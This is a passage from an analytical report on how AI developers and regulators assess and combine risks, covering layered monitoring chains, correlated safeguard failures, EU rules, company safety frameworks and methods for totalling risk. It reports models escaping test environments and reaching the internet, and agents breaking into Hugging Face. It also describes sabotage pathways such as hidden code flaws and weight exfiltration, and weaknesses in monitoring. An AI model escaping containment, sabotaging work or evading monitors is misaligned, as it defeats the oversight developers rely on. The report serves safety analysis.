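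Some layers are also steps in a single safeguard. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes, which look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewing model examines whatever the probes flag, and if it finds a problem, an investigating agent looks more closely. A problem generally reaches a person only if every step recognises it. If each step recognises 95% of the real problems it receives, the system catches about 0.95³, or 86%, and misses 14%. It would miss only 1 in 8,000 if any step could alert a person on its own and the steps missed problems independently.

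OpenAI reduces this weakness in two ways. It sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, and it sends activity from its most advanced training runs straight to review without using the probes. The later steps also cut false alarms, so the people at the end of the chain are not overwhelmed. But in a layer of protection analysis, the whole chain would count as one safeguard.

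Outside assessors will test part of this. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but noted that they fell short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, will assess whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question affects the others, because a clean record in internal use means much less if nobody could have seen the reasoning behind an attempt.

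### Breaches at several companies

Containment failures at different developers can share a cause outside any one of them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

If the same contractor had set up the tests for two developers, one wrong network setting could have caused breaches at both. Each developer would probably record a local mistake, and neither could see the link from its own hazard log. Similar breaches are only weak evidence of a shared contractor, because the developers run similar tests on models with similar abilities. An investigator would have to find out who built each test environment, who configured its network and what software they reused.

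If two developers use the same supplier's environment, a year without escapes at one is some evidence that the other's setup is secure. But if either finds a new gap, both should stop and check their setups.

### Why overlapping safeguards still help

Safeguards don't have to be independent to be worth having. In the example with ten hazards, the monitor cuts the total risk from 10% to 0.6%, even with a 5% chance that it is useless. Suppose the developer adds isolation that stops 90% of the remaining harms, but when the monitor is useless, there is an even chance that the isolation is useless too.

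| Safeguards | Total risk per year |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Monitor | 0.60% |
| Monitor and isolation, which often fail together | 0.28% |
| Monitor and isolation, if independent | 0.06% |

Isolation still cuts the risk by more than half. A developer that assumed independence would understate the remaining risk almost fivefold but would be right to add isolation.

In September 2026, a model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The mistake in the network settings did not affect the monitor, so the monitor could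 still catch the breach.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks where a model had misbehaved, it found that its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases.

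The replays are weaker evidence than the September incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the new system. They also use recordings of earlier behaviour, so they can't show how well the monitor would work on a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

An alert helps only if someone can act on it. OpenAI has built a control that can stop its research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if an experiment's own software can't shut itself down. But someone still has to give the order, and that person may depend on the same monitor for the warning.

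## How AI laws and company frameworks accept risk

A developer that knows how its hazards and safeguards are linked must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. European rules require this decision for the total risk as well as for each hazard, but they don't provide a method for making it. Most companies' frameworks set thresholds for each kind of danger but have no clear rule for combining them.

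### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The supplier must identify the system's risks, reduce them and keep reviewing them for as long as the system is in use. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the residual risk from each hazard to be judged acceptable, "as well as the overall residual risk". The mandatory part of MIL-STD-882E does not require a judgment on overall residual risk.

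Article 9 requires both the risk from each hazard and the total risk to be acceptable, so one unacceptable hazard is enough to rule out a system. Ziosi and colleagues list this as an unsettled question for the most capable general-purpose models. They also describe an older principle, "globally at least equivalent", which lets a company accept a higher risk in one place if it has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere. Under Article 9, such a trade could keep the total down, but it could not make up for a hazard that was unacceptable on its own.

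Article 9 does not set out how to judge the total risk. Paragraph 8 requires suppliers to test their systems against probability thresholds set in advance, so they may have some numbers to add. But the Act covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and these harms have no common unit. Suppose a recruitment system unfairly rejects 20 applicants a year and exposes the medical records of another 5. The supplier can count both, but Article 9 gives no way to weigh an exposed record against an unfair rejection. The supplier may well check that each figure is acceptable and conclude that the total must be too.

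Paragraph 3 also limits the article to risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. The overall judgement therefore leaves out risks that cannot be reduced in these ways, even though people are still exposed to them. Paragraph 4 mentions interactions between the Act's requirements, but not between hazards.

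These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm COBALT gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The EU delayed the duties because the technical standards and official guidelines were unfinished. Those standards would be a natural place to set out a method for judging total risk.

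### The EU code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's part on systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to manage such risks.

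A company that signs the code commits to determining whether each systemic risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. It may develop, sell or use the model only if they are. To reach this decision, the company:

1. defines measurable tiers for each risk, based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached
2. describes how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk
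3. justifies why this method keeps both acceptable
4. applies the method with a safety margin, in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed some of its abilities or someone gets around the safeguards

It then sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The company therefore designs its own method for assessing total risk, much as applicants for a reactor licence under Part 53 propose their own measures of risk. The AI Office will see the company's reasoning, but the code contains no standard method to compare it with. The code also accepts purely qualitative estimates, such as "moderate", and five moderate risks cannot be added into a total any more than five hazards coded 1D can.

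Under the code, the company reaches both judgements by applying its criteria to each risk. It could therefore argue that the overall risk is acceptable because each separate risk is, the same mistake that is easy to make with a hazard log. But the company must justify its method, which at least gives the AI Office grounds to reject that argument.

Even so, the research centre CSET considers the code's risk management far stricter than current industry practice. But following the code's structure does not make a model safe. METR (2025) published a template for a company safety framework that draws mainly on the code, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

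### NIST's sum of unmitigated risks

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes close to defining total risk. It describes residual risk as the risk that remains after treatment, but where it recommends that organisations document their residual risks, it defines them as "the sum of all unmitigated risks".

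These definitions can lead to different results. If a safeguard removes 90% of a hazard's risk, the remaining 10% is clearly residual under the first definition, but under the second an organisation could argue that it is no longer "unmitigated" and leave it out of the sum. NIST does not explain how to calculate the sum.

NIST also recommends that an organisation decide whether to go ahead with developing or deploying a system. This decision covers the whole system, but the framework does not require it to depend on the documented sum of risks, and each organisation chooses how much risk to tolerate.

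### Thresholds in one domain at a time

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks following commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Most cover two to four risk domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass casualties, manipulation and loss of human control. In each domain, the company sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of AI model ability at which it requires more safeguards.

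*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares all twelve frameworks. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself if moving from one generation of models to the next, such as from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and the faster pace lasts for several months. Anthropic has numbered safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Google DeepMind mostly uses a single "critical capability level" without grades below or above it.

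Companies also differ in how they respond when a model reaches a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues report that some, such as Meta, use thresholds to decide when to stop development or withhold a release, while others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use them to decide which safeguards to add.

A threshold describes what a model can do rather than how much harm it is likely to cause. Companies typically compare test results with thresholds and do not estimate the actual risk, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They therefore don't have to guess how many people would try to misuse the model, but they also have no probabilities to add up into a total risk.

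Setting a separate threshold for each domain can also put safeguards in the wrong place. Suppose the threshold in each of four domains corresponds to a 10 in 10,000 chance of severe harm a year, and crossing a threshold triggers safeguards that cut the risk in that domain tenfold. These figures are invented, and real frameworks do not attach probabilities like these to their thresholds.

| Chance of severe harm a year (per 10,000) | Model A | Model B |
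|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 9 | 11 |
| Weapons | 9 | 1 |
| Manipulation | 9 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 9 | 1 |
| Total before extra safeguards | 36 | 14 |
| Thresholds crossed | None | Cyberattacks |
| Total after extra safeguards | 36 | 4.1 |

Model A has almost nine times the risk of Model B but needs no extra safeguards. The FAA's old launch limits, which treated each hazard separately, had the same flaw.

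The sum could also understate Model A's risk, because abilities in different domains can combine. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone could use a highly autonomous model to help carry out a cyberattack. A model slightly below the threshold in both autonomy and hacking might therefore be more dangerous than one well above the threshold in hacking alone. The paper recommends evaluating how capabilities interact, and how models interact with one another.

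A company could include a rule for models that come close to several thresholds at once, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks tend to accept risks individually, and that the criteria for accepting them together are "often absent or left implicit". They attribute this partly to the variety of risks, which range from financial losses to discrimination and are not equally measurable. That makes it hard to combine the risks into a single number, but it doesn't explain why a framework would have no rule for Model A.

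### Harm without a probability

A company also needs to decide how much risk it will tolerate to judge whether its total risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on this in an assessment with 65 criteria, each marked from 0% to 100%. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

The better frameworks describe the harm the company wants to prevent:

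| Company | Harm described in its framework |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| Meta | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it does not define |

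None of the twelve combines severity with a probability. OpenAI's description, for example, is consistent with accepting either a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of such a disaster each year. xAI sets no tolerance for loss of control, and Google DeepMind considers its thresholds for misaligned models too exploratory for acceptance criteria.

The frameworks are just as vague about how well safeguards must work. No company commits to a measurable standard, such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules) below 1%. So even a company that knew how dangerous its model was without safeguards could not use its framework to work out how much risk remains with them in place.

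Stelling and colleagues found that the AI frameworks also often leave open who has the final say or a veto. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic describes a senior risk officer in detail, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. In MIL-STD-882E programmes, by contrast, a more senior official must sign off on a higher risk.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance. The companies therefore can't solve this problem just by learning from one another.

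These scores have important limits. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, or did at the time, and took their criteria from a framework that some of them had helped write and that they describe as an aspirational standard. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies scored. The scores measure what a company has promised in its framework, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly. Some of the frameworks have since changed. For example, the assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026.

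A company could also get full marks on the scoring's basic criterion for risk tolerance without setting a limit on its total risk, because it only has to state the most risk it will accept in each domain.

These documents are gaining legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. If a company's framework makes no commitment about total risk, the company cannot violate it by letting that total grow.

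### Anthropic's overall rating for sabotage

Anthropic has judged several risks together, but only within one domain. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions the model might take on its own initiative within the organisations using it. Anthropic considered several ways this could happen, such as the model doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding flaws in code or copying its own weights out of the company. It rated the overall risk as very low but not completely negligible.

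Anthropic reached this rating by making an overall judgement, not by adding up probabilities. It relied on arguments that apply to every pathway, mainly that the model did not seem to have consistent dangerous goals, would struggle to hide such goals and worked under some monitoring. It then looked at what might go wrong in each pathway. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, but disagreed with some of the reasoning.

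This approach suits pathways that may all stem from one disposition, but a mistake about the model's goals would affect all of them. Without numbers, a reader cannot tell whether several very low risks add up to a very low total.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy makes risk reports central to the process. An overall rating for sabotage risk still does not cover misuse, so someone would have to combine it with the risks in other domains to judge the model's total risk.

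### The case for marginal risk

Some frameworks let a company consider only marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. Suppose a model gives instructions for a dangerous experiment, and anyone can find the same instructions with a search engine. Withholding the model would deprive people of its benefits without making the experiment harder. Researchers can measure what a model adds by running an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

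Marginal risk also fits the principle that companies should answer for what they control. A developer cannot withdraw a competitor's model. If only one developer adds strict safeguards, people who want to do harm may switch to a competitor, and so may some ordinary customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both included clauses of this kind in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk "would be small". It said it would then also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate that risk. Meta's framework has a similar effect, because its thresholds apply only to models that would "uniquely enable" a disaster.

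The EU code also contains a relative standard. Its rules on protecting models from theft do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little. But whenever someone publishes the weights of a more capable model, companies can stop applying these rules to every weaker model they own.

### How small additions accumulate

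Raman and colleagues accept that marginal risk is a useful comparison but warn of a "slippery slope" if each new model is compared with the models already available. Every release then becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack is 10 in 1,000 a year, and a company may release a model if it raises that chance by no more than 5%. Five companies each release four models a year, and every release uses the full allowance. The table shows the risk if the baseline moves with each release and if it stays at the original level.

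| Releases | Time | Chance of an attack with a moving baseline (per 1,000 a year) | Highest chance allowed with a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 6 months | 16.3 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 1 year | 26.5 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 2 years | 70.4 | 10.5 |

After two years, the risk is seven times the original level, although no company has raised it by more than 5% in one step. The many small changes at the reactor added up in a similar way, but a single operator makes all the changes there and can recalculate the plant's total risk, whereas each company makes only a fifth of the releases.

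Real releases would not all use the full allowance, and some might reduce risk, for example by helping defenders fix software. Raman and colleagues object to a rule that would not prevent risk from growing in this way, but they give no measurements showing that it has.

Small additions are also hard to detect. Raman and colleagues recommend looking for at least "substantial" increases in marginal risk, which they define as greater than detectable. But if an uplift study can detect only increases of 20% or more, a series of models that each raise the risk by 10% would pass, and eight of them would more than double it. Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer could compare its limit with the upper end of a study's range of uncertainty instead of the average. If a study finds an average increase of 4% but cannot rule out 12%, the model is within a 5% limit by the average but over it by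 the upper end. The developer would then need a larger study.

Two companies can also each claim a small marginal risk when their combined effect is large. Suppose each has a model that would double the risk of an attack, but a second such model would add almost nothing once the first was available. If each company expects the other to release anyway, each can treat its own contribution as close to zero. Both release, and the risk doubles. The first release causes almost all of the increase, so the calculation is correct only for the company that releases second.

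A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers if the total risk turns out to be too high, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the risk they add is permanent. Raman and colleagues therefore oppose judging a new open model by how much riskier it is than the previous one. They recommend a wider safety margin for open models, such as a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert.

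Companies can also change the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

A developer can track accumulated risk by comparing each release with the models already available and with a world without AI assistance. The first comparison shows how much risk the release adds, and the second shows the total increase in risk. But ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring risk factors outside their own models, such as attackers' growing skills. Without such monitoring, a company would struggle to make either comparison.

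Under the code, each company judges only the risks from its own model, so several companies could each report an acceptable overall risk while the combined risk from their models was too high. The AI Office is better placed than any company to notice this, because it receives a report from each signatory before a model goes on the European market, while no company can see all of its competitors' test results.

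## Setting and testing a limit on an AI system's total risk

The EU code and the companies' frameworks leave developers to decide how to judge total risk. A developer could estimate each risk and add them up, apply a decision rule to harms that have no common unit, work out what would happen if a shared cause were present, or count the harm once the system is in use.

The limit has to state a period and a setup, whichever method is used. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, defines risk as expected harm over a stated time and notes that the same model can pose a different risk when its data, computing resources or conditions of use change.

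### Adding up estimated harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the nuclear industry's method into a workbook. Assessors go through a list of the system's abilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could harm. For each, they write scenarios that lead step by step to a harm. They give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, which run from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

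The overall figure on the workbook's report card is the highest risk level of any scenario, not a sum, so a model with one scenario at level 7 gets the same figure as a model with forty. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that milder scenarios could not dilute the worst one, and they warn that any single figure hides differences between kinds of risk. The workbook also counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a reader can estimate the total. For example, if forty scenarios each have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a given level of harm, the chance that at least one of them does is at most 4%, by Boole's inequality.

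In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate expected harm by multiplying four quantities for each type of attack: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They first estimate these values for attacks made without AI, using historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist reviews the estimates. A panel of experts then estimates the values for attacks aided by AI models that can solve test problems of increasing difficulty. A computer simulation draws values from the experts' ranges and produces a range for the yearly damage.

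Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In seven of them, the best AI models of the time raised the estimated risk. Only nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, so the human panel covered just one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. A language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios.

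On the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts mostly agreed about probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts often gave much lower estimates, by up to 70%, for quantities such as the number of attackers. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the added risk was in places more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

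A later paper, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), comes close to a total for one domain by adding up the cyber harm that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cause through several types of attacker. It starts from an external estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under the paper's central assumptions, a company that wanted to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year would have to limit effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if the public could use the model through the company's servers.

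This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. The result is proportional to the baseline, so the baseline's range alone gives $13 billion to $133 billion. The true uncertainty is wider, because Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs themselves as illustrations. The $1 billion benchmark is also an imperfect comparison, because it comes from California's SB-53, which applies it to a single incident, not a year's total.

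Models of this kind can also leave out dependence between their inputs. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little, resulting in 1,000 attempts a year with a 1% success rate, or a lot, resulting in 3,000 attempts with a 3% success rate. Multiplying the average number of attempts (2,000) by the average success rate (2%) gives 40 successful attacks a year. But the two cases produce 10 and 90, so the true average is 50. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the link between the success rate and the number of attackers. They also assign no probability to routes to success that they have not modelled, and they expect their method to understate the total where a few attacks cause most of the damage.

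For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support a number. A total across domains would therefore have a large gap, even if everyone agreed on how to compare stolen money with deaths.

### Three rules for harms with no common unit

A company can still reach a decision without expressing everything in dollars. Suppose it wants to replace an AI system that advises patients and handles their bills. The figures below are invented. Within each row, points are proportional to expected harm, and the weight is the company's judgement of how much one point in that row matters.

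| Hazard | Weight | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Fraud | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Privacy breaches | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Unfair refusals | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Unauthorised actions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 49 | 42 |

Under a veto rule, one unacceptable risk stops the release. If the company allows no more than 8 points for any hazard, the new version fails because of its fraud score. The thresholds that Raman and colleagues recommend for separate categories of risk work similarly. A veto needs no weights, but it puts no useful limit on the total. A version with 8 points in every row would pass with a weighted total of 80.

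If the company instead limits the weighted sum to 45, the new version passes. That result depends on the weights, though, and no one can measure how many privacy breaches are as bad as one piece of dangerous advice.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which compares a new system with an existing one and lets a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. With the same weights, the new version passes because its score of 42 is below the current version's 49. If the current version had scored 41, the new one would fail, even though its own risk would be the same.

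With this comparison, the company does not have to defend a fixed limit, but the existing system may itself be too dangerous, and a model with new abilities may have no good equivalent. The rule also does not account for who bears the risk. Here patients get safer advice while fraud becomes more common, and the patients who benefit may not be the people who are defrauded.

Changing one weight can reverse two of the answers. If the company gives fraud a weight of 3 instead of 1, the new version scores 60 and the current one 59, so the new version fails both the weighted-sum test and the comparison. A company that picks its weights after seeing the scores could justify either decision, so it should set them beforehand and check whether other reasonable weights would change the result.

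A combination would probably work better than any of the three alone. The company could keep vetoes for harms that no improvement elsewhere should excuse, and set a weighted limit on the total risk.

### Accepting risks by cause

All three rules start from a list of separate hazards, so they can still miss a cause that several hazards share. A developer could address this by regrouping its hazard log by cause. This would apply the earlier methods, though neither Wisakanto and colleagues nor Murray and colleagues propose it. Wisakanto and colleagues do something close to it when they raise one ability at a time to the highest level plausible for the system, hold the rest fixed and ask what harm becomes possible. Murray and colleagues can represent a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as one factor that affects several steps.

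Suppose a model's log has ten entries, numbered here for reference:

1. cyber misuse
2. biological misuse
3. fraud
4. deception
5. unauthorised action
6. sabotaged code
7. escape from a test environment
8. tampering with records
9. privacy leaks
10. dangerous medical advice

With no shared cause present, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year. The developer then assumes each cause in turn is present and estimates the entries again:

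| Assumed condition | Entries affected | Yearly risk of each affected entry | Expected harms per year, all ten entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | | 0.010 |
| The model tends to cheat | 4 to 8 | 1 in 20 | 0.255 |
| A new jailbreak defeats refusal training | 1 to 3 | 1 in 25 | 0.127 |
| The monitor is ineffective | 1 to 8 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 |
| The model hacks better than tests showed | 1, 5 and 7 | 1 in 50 | 0.067 |

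If the developer will tolerate at most 0.1 expected harms a year under any one of these conditions, the first two causes exceed the limit, though no single entry in the original log looked alarming. One official would also have to accept the whole risk from cheating, instead of five officials each accepting one entry.

Regrouping the log by cause also makes combinations easier to check, because it reduces the possible pairs from 45 among ten entries to six among four causes. Suppose the monitor normally stops nine in ten harms from entries 1 to 8. If the model tends to cheat and the monitor is also ineffective, entries 4 to 8 each have a 1 in 2 chance of causing harm, and the expected total is about 2.5 harms a year. Adding the two separate increases to the starting risk would give only 0.33 harms a year.

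The developer can judge these cases without knowing how likely a hidden disposition is, which is the number it is least able to estimate. It still needs to know how much harm would follow, and tests on a copy trained to misbehave could provide some evidence. The method doesn't work if the developer assumes every cause in its most extreme form, because almost any capable model would then fail. It also doesn't cover causes nobody has thought of.

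### Counting harm in use

Measuring outcomes includes harm from causes that nobody listed. If a driverless car crashes, the crash counts whether the cause was a faulty sensor, a strange road layout or two small errors that nobody had considered together. Dividing the number of crashes by the number of miles driven gives a crash rate that anyone can compare with that of human drivers on similar roads.

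Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has enough miles to do this. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, researchers analyzed 56.7 million miles of its driving and reported about 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had. The researchers work for Waymo, and the result depends on how well they matched the human benchmark to the taxis' routes. Waymo's published guidelines for approving new software combine predicted collision risk with other criteria, such as cybersecurity, rather than relying on past crash rates alone.

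Even this much driving was too little to compare death rates. Americans have recently had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had fewer than one over the study's miles. If a type of event never happens in a long record, its true rate is below about three divided by the length of that record, with 95% confidence. A fleet would therefore need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven much further since the study, so the comparison can eventually be made for large fleets, provided that software updates do not change the risk too much while the miles accumulate.

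The same rule makes it impractical to measure the risk of an AI catastrophe directly. To show that a model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one in a year, a developer would need about 3,000 years without one, but it will probably replace the model within a year or two. Running thousands of copies would not reduce that time much, because they share the same weights and may all respond to the same trigger. And if a catastrophe did happen, the measurement would come too late to prevent it.

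Smaller AI harms are frequent enough to count, but the records are poor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates both the harm and the number of people exposed, and bases its overall confidence on the weaker of the two estimates. Public incident databases give only a minimum for the harm. A taxi company can measure exposure from its own mileage, but an analyst studying fraud with cloned voices might have to estimate it by combining census data on age with surveys about scams. In some cases the evidence cannot support even an order-of-magnitude estimate.

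A calculated total risk can still be checked against measured harm. If a model predicts that AI will raise cyber damage tenfold and consistent yearly figures show no change, Murray and colleagues would take that as strong evidence against the model and review its inputs. But if fraud hasn't risen, that is much weaker evidence about the risk from biological weapons, because the two risks may have little in common.

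### When a rough estimate is enough

Critics can fairly object that these totals look more exact than they are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies five factors, starting with the number of queries a platform receives, to get a yearly legal liability of about $10,000. The paper includes this figure only to show how the calculation works. The liability would be about $2.4 million if all five factors were three times too low, and about $41 if they were all three times too high. Raman and colleagues make a similar point about rare disasters, where an estimate may give only a very broad range instead of a clear line.

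But a company that releases a model has already judged its total risk acceptable, whether or not anyone wrote down a number. Without an estimate, the judgement is just harder to check. And a broad range can be enough for a decision. The table applies the range from the cyber estimate to three levels of access, using the $1 billion limit:

| Effective access, compared with public access | Added harm per year, low to high | Result |
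|---|---|---|
| 100% | $13 billion to $133 billion | Over the limit throughout |
| 5% | $0.7 billion to $6.7 billion | Unclear |
| 0.5% | $0.07 billion to $0.7 billion | Within the limit throughout |

The estimate is too rough to settle the middle case. The developer could tighten access or gather better evidence in that case, and until it does, a cautious rule would treat the model as over the limit. The other two results hold across a tenfold range, although a large enough error in the remaining inputs could still change them.

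The objection that some harms cannot be compared is harder to answer, because weighing deaths against lost privacy is a moral choice. But the company makes that choice anyway when it approves a release. If it writes down its weights or vetoes, the people at risk can at least dispute them. Where no weight seems defensible, the company can show several totals side by side.

Unlisted hazards are the most serious problem for any calculated total. A developer could reserve part of its limit for them, as NASA's guidelines recommend for new spacecraft. NASA could base the size of its reserve on decades of flight records, but AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophes. The size of any reserve they choose will therefore be largely a guess, though almost certainly a better one than reserving nothing.

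An outsider would need evidence about the safeguards as well as the arithmetic. To check a claim that access is down to 0.5%, Anterola and colleagues would have auditors examine how often identity checks accept the wrong customers, how often users get past the monitoring, and how well the company protects accounts and model weights. They note that no body can yet enforce a common minimum standard across companies. For now, a developer that limits its total risk mostly decides for itself whether it has stayed within the limit.
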